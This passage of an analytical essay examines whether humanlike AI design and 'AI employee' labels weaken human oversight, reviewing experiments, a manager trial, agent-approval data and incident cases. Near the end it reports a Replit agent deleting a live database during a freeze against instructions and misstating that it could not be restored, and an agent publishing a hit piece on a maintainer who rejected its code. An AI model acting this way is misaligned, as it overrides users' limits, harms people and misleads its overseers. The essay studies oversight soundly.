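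The average d′ rose to 4.54 with a third voice, whose pitch went up, as in a question, only on the wrong part of the advice. The researchers had trained the students to recognise this change in tone, so the voice worked as an almost perfect error alarm. A red light beside the wrong part could have given the same information.

If Robin's "I'm happy with this one" appears beside every invoice, it carries no information about errors, like the random intonation. It would be more useful if the software displayed it only when the bank details matched a verified record, and otherwise displayed "I'm not sure about this account", though "Account not verified" would be just as informative. SAM's voice signalled its mistakes, but real software can't always detect its own. A manager who had learned to rely on these warnings would be poorly prepared for a convincing fraud that triggered none.

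Simple humanlike cues can also have no measurable effect. Cockram, Bartlett and McCarley (2023), in *Simple manipulations of anthropomorphism fail to induce perceptions of humanness*, had people judge whether a hypothetical nuclear reactor was safe, with help from an agent that was right 93% of the time. The humanlike cues raised neither trust nor performance, and there was no evidence that participants saw any version as more human than another. This result can help designers decide whether to add such cues, but it can't show what happens when an operator sees a machine as humanlike. In *Exploring the Effect of Anthropomorphic Design on Trust in Industrial Robots*, 65 people worked with a virtual assembly robot, and their trust ratings did not differ significantly between a mechanical and a humanlike version.

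### When the machine gets worse

Humanlike design may matter more when a machine that used to be reliable starts to fail. In three experiments reported in *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016), people received advice from a computer, an on-screen avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less accurate. Trust held up better with the more humanlike agents, especially when people were less certain of the right answer. The differences largely disappeared when the agents also tried to repair trust as a person might.

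The paper on the military mission describes an experiment of this kind in which people initially trusted the humanlike agents less than the plain computer. Trust that starts lower and falls more slowly could end up above or below trust in the plain computer, depending on how bad the advice becomes.

Slow loss of trust could let more wrong invoices through. Suppose a software update raises the share of wrong invoices from 2% to 10%, and the manager, who handles 20 invoices a day, starts opening them again only after suspecting that something has changed. If that takes ten working days longer with Robin than with the invoice tool, 20 more wrong invoices go unchecked, and checking would have caught about 12 of them. The ten days are invented, and de Visser and colleagues measured trust in advice, which may not predict how soon people start checking again. But if the effect extends to oversight,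 short trials with a steadily reliable machine would miss it.

### Machines that people like but follow less

Some researchers have found the opposite effect on compliance. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) reports four experiments by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni, who expected people to follow agents they liked. In the first, people answered trivia questions, then could change their answers after seeing an AI's. The more humanlike they rated the AI, the less often they changed their answers. In the second, people considered moral choices, such as what to do when a restaurant had undercharged them. They liked a humanlike voice agent better but listened more to a robotic one.

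The trivia result is a correlation, so it can't show that seeing the AI as humanlike made people less willing to change their answers. Perhaps people who knew a lot of trivia felt more at ease with the AI and also needed its help less. The voice-agent experiment is better evidence about design because participants interacted with different versions.

In the other two experiments, people cooperated less over time with a humanlike agent in a prisoner's dilemma game, and did not consistently obey either kind of agent in a driving simulation. Georgia Tech attributes the overall pattern to people's tendency to see machines as more objective than humans, which is much like Sundar's machine heuristic. In a 2017 study of the hormone oxytocin in 84 men, de Visser's group also found that participants given a placebo complied less as the aid became more humanlike.

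If this tendency leads the manager to question Robin more than the invoice tool, the effect on oversight depends on which payments they question. Georgia Tech treats people's greater obedience to robotic-sounding AI as an advantage, which it probably is for a robotic guide dog that steers its owner away from traffic. But an overseer's job includes refusing when the machine is wrong. If Robin's manner led the manager to reject more valid payments but no more fraudulent ones, suppliers would wait longer for their money with no reduction in fraud.

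A system's manner can also affect what people say about it without affecting what they do. Carter and colleagues describe an investment game in which players preferred automated partners with more realistic faces but did not entrust them with more money. Pak and colleagues cite an analysis of 25 earlier studies in which adding a humanlike face explained less than 3% of the variation in people's opinions of an interface, and even less of the variation in their performance.

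Language models might have stronger effects because they can hold a conversation. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* cites several experiments in which people trusted a system more when it had a voice than when it used only text. In another, young adults trusted a customer service agent more when it referred to itself as "I" and paused before replying. The agent's wording and timing changed together, so either could have made the difference. These experiments measured trust, and someone who trusts an assistant more will not necessarily miss more of its mistakes.

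### Attention taken by a face

A humanlike design could also make people miss faults by distracting them. Carter and colleagues mention that people found an industrial robot's face "distracting" and trusted the robot less. An operator who watches a robot's eyes has less attention left for its gripper, and so could miss more faults even while feeling fully responsible and not trusting the robot much.

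Robin's portrait is small and still, so it probably draws little of the manager's attention away from an account number. An animated assistant that talked while the manager was reading would be more likely to distract them. But Carter and colleagues also list experiments with a simulated bomb disposal robot, a pothole-spotting drone and an industrial robot in which humanlike design did not affect behaviour such as relying on the machine or dividing attention.

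### What a direct test would need

The results vary partly because the researchers measured different things.

| Source | Humanlike cue | Task | Outcome | Effect of the more humanlike version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pak and colleagues | Doctor's photograph | Diabetes questions | Accepting suggestions, accuracy | More acceptance, similar accuracy |
| Gall and Stanton | Human face and spoken greeting | Guiding aircraft | Accepting recommendations | More acceptance |
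| Holbrook and colleagues | Humanoid body and speech | Identifying targets | Giving way to random advice | Slightly more, possibly by chance |
| Carter and colleagues | Robot image, varied intonation | Identifying ships | Telling right advice from wrong | No clear difference |
| Cockram and colleagues | Simple cues | Judging a reactor's safety | Trust, performance | No improvement |
| de Visser and colleagues | Avatar or human adviser | Using advice that got worse | Trust | Slower loss of trust |
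| Georgia Tech | Humanlike voice agent | Moral choices | Following advice | Less compliance |

Most of the clear increases are in trust or acceptance. They don't establish that people caught fewer faults, because more acceptance can mean better use of good advice. The other experiments found no clear difference, but that isn't strong evidence of safety. Cockram and colleagues had no sign that their cues made the agent seem more human. Carter and colleagues tested a system that was wrong half the time, and operators who know that a machine is often wrong have a reason to stay alert. Complacency is a bigger danger with a machine that is nearly always right.

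A direct test would use two versions of the robot in the circuit-board task. Both would leave the same rare defects unmarked, but only one would have a name, a face and a friendly manner. The researchers would check that people saw that version as more humanlike, then count the defects people found with each version.

Such a test would also need many more people than most of these experiments had. People teamed with Panda varied widely in how many of the five defects they found, with a standard deviation of 1.6. If a humanlike manner made people miss half a defect more on average, researchers would need about 160 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Cymek and colleagues had about 20, and Pak and colleagues had 30 people with each version of the app. Planting more defects would make each person's score more precise, but it would also make the robot look unreliable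 and people more wary. Recruiting more people avoids that problem, which is one advantage of the large trial in which managers reviewed work from an "AI tool" or an "AI employee".

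## A trial with managers: the same work from an "AI tool" or an "AI employee"

Wiles and colleagues ran the trial that comes closest to testing the worry about Robin. They asked managers to find errors in identical documents and varied only the description of the drafter. Among the 813 managers analysed, those told that an "AI employee" had written the drafts caught about as many errors as those told that an AI tool had. The label had no statistically significant average effect on any main outcome. The "AI employee" label did worsen checking among managers whose firms already list AI agents on an organisational chart, and most of the publicity has been about that smaller group.

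### Who took part

The researchers recruited 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources (HR) and finance through a commercial network of experts. All worked in the private sector, had at least two years' experience, and reviewed budgets, job descriptions or similar documents at least once a quarter. They were much closer to real overseers than the students and online volunteers used in most of the robot experiments.

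In an initial survey, 31% of respondents said their organisation's leaders present AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said their company had AI agents "listed on our org and/or work charts". A work chart shows which people and AI systems handle which work.

Among managers whose firms list AI agents on the chart, 76% said the organisation presents AI as a tool and 51% said it presents AI as a teammate, so many firms evidently do both. These managers were also more likely to work for very large companies, with about 31% in firms with more than 10,000 employees, compared with 17% of the other managers.

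### Five drafts in twenty minutes

About a week later, 857 of the managers came back for the experiment. The researchers dropped 44 who failed a simple attention check. HR managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budget documents, all with planted errors. They had 20 minutes to get through as many of the five drafts as they could, flagging and commenting on anything that looked wrong.

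Each manager read one of three introductions, assigned at random. One group (261 people) read that they had used an AI tool to write the drafts. Another (274) read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and the third (278) read that the author was Alex, a human employee who reported to them.

After the review, managers could ask for someone else to recheck the documents. They also divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the organisation's leaders, the AI system and anyone else.

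### How the F1 score works

The researchers scored managers' checking with F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a manager's flags that mark a real error, and recall is the share of the real errors that the manager flags.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score rewards managers for telling errors from sound work. Suppose the documents contain 20 errors, and a manager flags ten passages and is right about seven. Precision is 0.70, recall is 0.35 and F1 is 0.47. If the manager is right about only six of the ten, F1 falls to 0.40. A manager who flags 100 passages to be safe might catch all 20 errors, but their precision would be 0.20 and their F1 only 0.33.

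Managers who flagged nothing or never submitted the documents have no F1 score. This excluded 100 of the 813 managers, possibly including some of the least careful. The share who failed to submit was similar across the three introductions, so missing submissions probably don't explain the results.

### Results for all managers

F1 averaged 0.48 with the tool and was 0.003 lower with ALEX-3. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a drop of about 0.04 to a rise of about 0.03, so an average decline of more than about 8% is unlikely. This null result is more informative than most from the robot experiments because about 240 managers in each group had a score.

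Managers gave themselves 59 of the 100 accountability points when the work came from the tool, and 1.5 fewer when it came from ALEX-3. They gave the AI system 3.1 points more with ALEX-3 than with the tool, a difference that falls short of the usual threshold for significance. With ALEX-3, they were also more likely to say they would be comfortable managing an AI employee (up 11 percentage points from 58%), but no keener to adopt AI at work.

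The managers also checked the human's work no better than the tool's, with average F1 scores only 0.001 apart. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reported that managers checked most carefully when they thought a human had done the work, but that isn't true of the whole sample.

When the researchers asked who had drafted the documents, which the introduction had stated, about 76% of the tool group answered correctly, compared with 89% of the ALEX-3 group. If some of the tool group pictured a human or an AI employee, the label's true effect could be somewhat larger than the measured one.

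Managers in the tool group caught only 41% of the errors. For a company that relies on such reviews, the 59% they missed may be a bigger problem than the label.

### Firms that list AI agents on a chart

The researchers then compared managers whose firms list AI agents on a chart with managers whose firms don't. The last three columns below show the change when ALEX-3 replaced the tool.

| Outcome | Average with AI tool | Change, all managers | Change, firms that don't list agents | Change, firms that list agents |
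|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.48 | −0.003 | +0.015 | −0.069 |
| Asked for a second review when it could cost them | 46% | +2 points | −3 points | +22 points |
| Accountability given to self | 59 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −9.3 |
| Accountability given to the AI system | 14 | +3.1 | +1.7 | +8.4 |

In firms that list agents, F1 averaged 0.44 with the tool, so the drop was about 16%. Requests for a second review rose from 50% to about 72%. Managers' own share of accountability fell from 51 points to about 42, and the AI system's rose from 19 to about 27. The points had to add up to 100, so some of the fall in managers' share could reflect the AI's gain.

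These results fit the researchers' expectation that the label would matter mainly where AI agents already have formal roles. In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles compares using the label to naming a spreadsheet Steve and eventually blaming Steve for your own mistakes.

Wiles and colleagues describe the shift in points as evidence of their "accountability wedge", since the AI system can't answer for the share that managers give it. But managers also gave the tool 19 points in these firms and 12 in the others, so calling the software an employee seems to have widened an existing gap. Managers still gave themselves the largest share under either label.

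### How strong the subgroup evidence is

An effect may appear in one group and not in another by chance, even if it is the same size in both. To check for this, the researchers estimated how much the label's effect differed between firms that list agents and firms that don't, a difference statisticians call an interaction.

| Outcome | Difference between the two kinds of firm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
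| F1 score | −0.084 | −0.16 to −0.01 |
| Costly requests for a second review | +25 points | +8 to +42 points |
| Accountability given to self | −9.8 points | −20.1 to +0.4 points |
| Accountability given to the AI system | +6.7 points | −0.7 to +14.2 points |

The rise in requests for a second review is the best-supported result. The F1 interval barely excludes zero, and both accountability intervals include it. The graphs in the March 2026 draft show 90% intervals, which are narrower and make the estimates look more certain.

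Researchers who test several outcomes are more likely to get a significant result by chance. A standard correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125. The result for requests meets that threshold, with a p-value of about 0.004, but the result for F1 does not, at about 0.03.

The subgroup is also small. Wiles and colleagues don't report its size, but 23% of 813 would be about 187 people, or roughly 62 for each label. Not everyone has an F1 score, so that comparison would have about 55 for each label. With so few people, only a large estimated difference can reach significance, so a significant estimate is likely to exaggerate the true effect.

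It also matters whether the researchers chose this subgroup before they saw the data. The trial's public registry entry, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the outcomes and the plan to analyse about 790 people. The public part of the entry doesn't mention organisational charts, and the full analysis plan isn't available. Ragnar Heil, who writes a newsletter about AI agents and read a later version of the paper by Wiles and colleagues, reports that the split by chart was not the primary one the researchers had registered. However, they asked about charts before showing anyone a label, so the label can't have influenced who was in the subgroup.

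The researchers did not randomly assign firms to list their AI agents, however, and managers in firms that do so differ in other ways. They did not find the same pattern when they checked daily AI use, the technology industry and company size. They reported no similar check for whether leaders call AI a teammate or for seniority, although 43% of managers in firms that list agents were below director level, compared with 30% elsewhere. Listing agents might reflect some other feature of these workplaces that makes people respond to the label.

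### The comparison with a human employee

Wiles and colleagues included a human employee, Alex, to test whether managers relax whenever a subordinate does the work. They conclude that managers don't, because the interaction is just as large when they compare ALEX-3 with Alex as when they compare it with the tool.

But the two interactions are identical for every outcome because they come from the same statistical model, which assumes that replacing the tool with Alex has the same effect in both kinds of firm. Changing the comparison group therefore doesn't test anything new.

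This assumption also affects the estimates for firms that list agents, where managers seem to have done relatively well with Alex. When the researchers let Alex's effect vary between the two kinds of firm, F1 in firms that list agents was 0.052 higher with Alex than with the tool. In the main model, those higher scores raise the baseline against which ALEX-3 is compared. A direct comparison between ALEX-3 and the tool in these firms would probably show a somewhat smaller drop than 0.069, with more uncertainty.

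### Less accountability without worse checking

The trial also provides tentative evidence that people can shift accountability onto an AI without checking its work any less. In firms with fewer than 1,000 employees, managers assigned the AI system 5.5 points more accountability when they thought ALEX-3 had written the drafts (p of about 0.006). Their F1 scores (+0.005) and requests for a second review hardly changed.

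The researchers looked at company size only to rule it out as an explanation, so this result needs the same caution as the others. Still, it is a reason not to assume that managers in firms that list agents missed errors because they gave up some accountability. The researchers could test this by checking whether the individual managers who gave up the most accountability also missed the most errors, but they do not report doing so.

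Wiles has offered two explanations for the weaker checking. Wiles told HRD that the managers feel "it's already not my job", and don't necessarily think the AI's work is so good. In the earlier model of the decision to check, this feeling lowers *s*, the share of a loss that the manager expects to answer for. According to the same article, managers also tend to assume that their organisation wouldn't have given them a bad AI employee. This assumption lowers *p*, the estimated chance of an error.

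The managers rated their confidence in signing off the documents. Those in firms that list agents were no more confident with ALEX-3 than with the tool, which is slight evidence against the explanation based on trust. But the managers had just reviewed the documents, so they may have based their confidence on what they found, and the reported questions didn't cover how many errors they had expected.

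### Asking somebody else to check

Nearly everyone asked for a second review when it was free, including 98% of managers who had the tool and worked in firms that don't list agents. The researchers therefore offered the choice again, but this time managers who asked for a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. The 22-point increase comes from this second version.

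Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, called the extra requests "passing the buck" in the Fortune article *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026). In the later version that Heil read, Wiles and colleagues compare the documents to a hot potato. They suggest that asking for a review is attractive partly because it "creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone".

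But it makes sense for someone who has missed most of the errors to ask for help. In firms that list agents, managers' decisions about whether to ask matched their performance in about 51% of cases with the tool and 68% with ALEX-3. The extra requests were better matched to poor checking, so they don't look much like shirking.

Much of that improvement could come simply from more managers asking, though. Suppose that 80 managers in 100 caught fewer than half the errors, so asking was the right choice for them. If 50 of the 100 ask at random, about 50 of the choices will be right. If 72 ask at random, about 63 will be right, although nobody has become a better judge of their own work. The match between managers' requests and how well they thought they had done did not improve significantly.

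The effect on the finished documents depends on the second reviewer, whom the trial didn't include. In firms that list agents, managers using the tool caught 37% of the errors, and half of the managers asked for a review. With ALEX-3, managers caught about 30%, and 72% asked for a review. If a second reviewer caught 37% of the remaining errors, the manager and the reviewer together would catch about 49% of the errors in both cases, and the only harm from the label would be 22 more reviews for every 100 managers.

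If second reviewers also relaxed and caught only 30% of the remaining errors, the total with ALEX-3 would fall to 45%. They might relax because of the label, or because they know a manager has already reviewed the document. Some errors may also be hard for anyone to spot, so a second reviewer might catch fewer of them than this calculation assumes.

### What changed along with the label

Although the documents were identical, the introductions differed in several ways. The finance version described the three authors as follows.

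| | AI tool | ALEX-3 | Alex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | None | ALEX-3 | Alex |
| Who produced the drafts | The manager, using the tool | The AI employee | The human employee |
| Time with the manager | "Recently started using" it | Six months | Six months, described as a recent hire |
| Place in the organisation | None mentioned | Direct report, on the department's chart | Direct report, on the department's chart |

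Any of these differences could affect how much managers check the work. A manager who "used" a tool has more reason to see the drafts as their own. Managers might take six months without a reported problem as a sign that ALEX-3 is reliable, while most people would look closely at the output of software they had just started using. If managers checked ALEX-3 less for that reason, they might also check a tool less after using it for six months.

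Alex had also been on the team for six months and had a place on the chart, but managers did not check Alex's work less carefully, so those details alone are less likely to explain the drop. They could still mean something different for software, since six months of steady output might persuade people that a program works, while they would still expect a new colleague to get tired sometimes.

ALEX-3 isn't very humanlike, either. It has no face, voice or first-person speech, its name ends in a number, and the introduction describes it as a "Generative Artificial Intelligence system". The trial mainly tested one of the cues that designers use, a social role. Robin's portrait and cheerful notes might have more effect, or none. The researchers don't report asking managers whether they thought ALEX-3 had a mind, so we can't tell from the trial whether anyone thought of it as a person.

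A further trial could separate these features by giving some managers a named tool they had used for six months and others an unnamed AI employee that had joined the week before. The first group would show whether familiarity alone weakens checking, and the second would show whether the role matters without familiarity.

The managers also only read about ALEX-3 in a paragraph. In an office, they would have seen its earlier work and would know whether anyone had got into trouble for one of its mistakes. That experience could make the label more or less convincing.

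### Versions of the paper and press reports

The preliminary draft of 13 March 2026 dates the survey and experiment to January 2025, which seems to be a mistake for January 2026. Bedard registered the trial on 6 January 2026, with the experiment due to run from 9 to 16 January. Boston University's ethics board had granted the trial an exemption in December 2025.

The figures have changed little since then. The abstract for an April talk, MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles* (2026), also gives a drop of 16%, but only for firms that list agents. HRD describes a version from July with the same figure. In the version that Heil described in November, the drop is 17%, and there is still no significant average effect on the number of errors caught.

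Wiles works at Boston University. The other three researchers, Megan Hsu, Julie Bedard and Matthew Kropp, work at the research institute of Boston Consulting Group (BCG). BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a summary of an article in Harvard Business Review, recommends that firms redesign their workflows, which is the kind of project that consultants sell. This is a reason to notice which results the firm chose to publicise, though it doesn't make the data wrong.

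BCG's summary reports that "more than 1,200 managers" found 18% fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee. That figure is close to the result in the March draft for firms that list agents, where recall fell by about 19%. Across all managers, recall fell by less than 1%. The 18% thus comes mainly from comparing two groups of perhaps 55 people each, rather than from the full sample. BCG's summary mentions neither the subgroup nor the lack of an average effect.

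Other accounts also left out the subgroup. Insights@Questrom, a site run by the business school where Wiles works, said that treating AI as human had "lowered quality control". Confluence (2026), a newsletter on AI and leadership, said that managers are more likely to miss critical errors and advised against changing organisational charts. HRD and the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, however, both explained that the drop occurred only where firms already list AI agents.

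Rogelberg also reports that managers in the ALEX-3 group worried 7% more about losing their jobs to AI and had 10% less trust in how their workplace would use it. In the March draft, however, about 21% of the tool group were worried about their jobs, and the share in the ALEX-3 group was less than one percentage point lower. The draft's survey does link job worries and lower trust to leaders who call AI a teammate or employee, but this is only a correlation. Those leaders may have made their staff anxious, or their companies may already have given people reason to worry.

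## How people supervise AI agents in practice, and who answers when they fail

People who supervise AI agents at work make a longer series of smaller decisions than the managers in the trial by Wiles and colleagues, who reviewed a handful of drafts in one sitting. An agent pauses for approval to run a command or delete a file, the person clicks yes or no, and a minute later the agent pauses again.

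Most records of people supervising AI agents come from software development, where agents are most common. None compares a humanlike agent with a plain one. Claude has a person's name and writes in the first person, but everyone in the usage data below worked with Claude, so the data can't show whether its name or manner matters. The records do show how much careful checking people do, which limits how much a name or a portrait could reduce it.

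### What people do when an agent asks permission

Claude Code is an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software. By default, it used to ask permission before each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click without reading, but careful reviewers would also approve nearly everything if nearly all the commands were harmless. People's responses to plans don't show which explanation is right, since they may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, while a routine command gives them little to disagree with.

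Anthropic also ran a coding study with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because people who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start.

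The testers had no projects of their own at risk, and people with real databases to lose might do better. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands. Having a person review every command as well would have stopped only six more.

A quarter of interactive sessions were already starting with permission requests switched off. Since August 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have used the automated check by default, and Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. In Baum and Laux's terms, the person has become less like a gate and more like a switch.

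Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how habits differ with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. Among those with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.)

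Anthropic suggests that experienced users have shifted to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. That may be right, but interruptions could rise even if nobody watched more closely, because someone who no longer approves individual actions has to interrupt the agent to stop one. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow or doing too much (17%).

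Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, where a mistake is presumably harder to spot. Only 0.8% of all the actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Claude itself made these classifications from limited context, and "a human in the loop" could mean anything from a careful review to a reflexive click.

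### Careful with code, less careful with commands

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports an August and September 2026 survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. The survey covered seven kinds of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands, and 64% of the developers said they often approved at least one kind without close review. The share was lowest for reading secrets (21%) and highest for connecting to the internet or other tools (36%).

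Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. These developers may take more care with code than with commands because colleagues will read the code under the developer's name, while a command may leave no trace in it. They could then feel strongly responsible for the code and give the commands little thought.

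Developers who knew about the risks didn't report being more careful either. Of those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers on safety-critical systems, where a failure could hurt someone, also reported approving six of the seven kinds of action without close review more often than other developers did.

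The survey relies on people's descriptions of their own habits, and its sample doesn't represent all developers. Those who take more risks may also run into more incidents, so the survey can't show that awareness makes anyone careless. But it gives little support to the idea that warnings alone will make approvers careful.

Some evidence suggests that responsibility affects how much people delegate. Wu and colleagues cite a survey of 448 Microsoft developers, who were less willing to let AI work autonomously when they were responsible for the outcome. But people who delegate less don't necessarily check the work they do delegate more carefully.

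### How developers keep up

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers about how they supervise agents. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, the researchers' company. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when people gave agents smaller tasks than many do now.

The developers set limits before an agent started, planned the work with it, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched it work, perhaps partly because they had split the job into small pieces that the agent finished quickly.

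When the developers reviewed the result, they relied on shortcuts. They skimmed summaries, took the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, or treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although tests written by the same agent may share the code's mistakes. They also tended to trust the agent in areas they didn't know, where they were least able to catch errors. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

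Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. The interviews can't show how many errors went unnoticed, because nobody planted errors to test for this.

Several developers found an agent's code harder to review than their own. "It's not your code you're reviewing, it's somebody else's," one said. Wiles and colleagues expect the label "AI employee" to create a similar distance, but these developers were talking about coding tools. Some of the distance people feel from an agent's work may come simply from not having done it themselves.

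Another developer read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on that developer's understanding of the code when making decisions. A developer building a prototype only for a demonstration was happy to let the agent "run wild". In these cases at least, checking depended on whether the developer expected to have to explain the result.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents makes people worse at it. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The agent also does the work that used to keep people's skills sharp, so they become less able to recognise mistakes. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because a more capable system leaves its operator less prepared for the rare occasions when it fails.

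They also describe a possible feedback loop. If companies train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour confident, oversimplified summaries. This would affect an agent's manner as well as its accuracy, and might produce notes like Robin's "I'm happy with this one" even if no designer wrote them.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that reviews earlier research and reports no new data. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test is consistent with fatigue within a session. The evidence that months of supervising agents erodes people's skills is weaker, and some of it comes from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge,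 while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise.

### Two hundred approvals a day

An approval can mean little simply because the person giving it has too many to check. Suppose the finance manager has 200 payments to approve each day and spends 20 seconds on each. That takes 67 minutes, which fits around other work, but 20 seconds is only enough time to read the supplier's name and the amount. A full check involves opening the original invoice, looking up last month's account number and occasionally ringing the supplier. If that takes three minutes on average, checking all 200 payments would take ten hours.

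Two of the 200 payments are false. A 20-second glance catches one false payment in ten, and a full check catches six in ten. These figures are invented, like those in the earlier model of the decision to check. Over a month of 20 working days, the results would be as follows.

| Time per payment | Time needed each day | False payments caught, out of 40 | False payments that go out |
|---|---|---|---|
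| No look at all | Almost none | 0 | 40 |
| 20 seconds | 1 hour 7 minutes | 4 | 36 |
| 3 minutes | 10 hours | 24 | 16 |

Now suppose the manager feels completely responsible and expects to answer for the whole of a $1,000 loss. Errors occur in 1% of payments, and a full check is 50 percentage points more likely than a glance to catch one, so a full check is worth $5 more to the manager. If an hour of their time costs $60, the extra 160 seconds cost less than $3. They would therefore want to check every payment fully, but that takes ten hours a day.

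If Robin's portrait and cheerful notes stopped the manager from looking at all, four more false payments would go out each month. Because the manager is short of time, 20 more already go out than would with full checks. A humanlike design can do more damage where people have time to check properly, because they are doing more checking that it could stop. In every row of the table, the log shows 200 approvals a day under the manager's name.

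### What people said after three failures

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an AI agent from Replit, a company that makes coding software. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, despite a freeze during which it was supposed to change nothing. When asked about it, the agent wrote, "This was a catastrophic failure on my part," and said it had panicked.

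The agent's admission of fault closely resembled a person's, but neither Lemkin nor Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, treated it as settling who was at fault. Lemkin called Replit "a tool, with flaws like every tool" and asked how anyone could use it in production. Masad called the deletion unacceptable and, according to NDTV, promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

The agent did mislead Lemkin by writing that the database could not be restored. He later restored it, and told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement. In this case, what the agent wrote affected his beliefs about the facts more than his view of who was responsible.

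Lemkin had also told the agent not to proceed without human approval, but nothing in the system prevented it from acting without that approval. One of Replit's remedies was to separate test databases from live ones automatically, which works whether or not the agent follows instructions.

In a case from February 2026, it wasn't clear at first which person was responsible for an AI agent's actions. According to Willison (2026), the agent proposed a small improvement to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain it, rejected the change, and the agent responded with a link to a blog post attacking him. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that the agent had gone through Shambaugh's earlier contributions and accused him of selfishness.

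The agent was called MJ Rathbun, but Shambaugh could only describe it as "of unknown ownership" in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Its operator came forward anonymously later that month. The Decoder reports that the operator called the affair a "social experiment", denied commissioning the post or reading it before publication, and apologised to Shambaugh.

That apology could come from someone who accepts having to answer for the agent but doesn't feel like the author of what it did, or from someone who wants to limit the damage. The operator didn't know about the post because they let the agent publish without review, so their ignorance is a weak excuse.

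The third case began in November 2022, when a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly indicated to Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after booking. Moffatt claimed $880, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's output.

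In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, according to the law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal concluded from this that Air Canada was "in effect" suggesting the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission" (Sookman, 2024). People often retell the case as if the airline had made that argument explicitly. An employee represented the airline, and apparently nobody presented evidence about what kind of chatbot it was or who had designed it.

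These cases became news because they were unusual, so they can't show how often people shift fault onto an agent. Everyone who spoke had money, customers or a reputation to protect, and there is no comparable case with a less humanlike machine. None of the three involved an approver who reviewed the harmful action and allowed it. The cases do show that a user can still hold the company that made an agent responsible after the agent writes a full confession, and that a named agent can be easier to find than the person who runs it.

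### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets out what providers of high-risk systems must do to make oversight possible. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

Article 26 applies from the same dates as Article 14, which are December 2027 for systems with certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Most coding agents fall outside both groups. If the invoice software fell into either group, a firm that gave its manager one hour to do ten hours of checking would struggle to argue that it had provided the necessary support.

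Article 14 of the AI Act makes providers responsible for enabling overseers to stay aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier (2025) argue that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address the causes of the bias, which include the system's design and the setting where people use it. They also question whether the Act should require only awareness when it could regulate the risk directly. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew about problems with agents did not report approving actions more carefully, which gives some support to that doubt.

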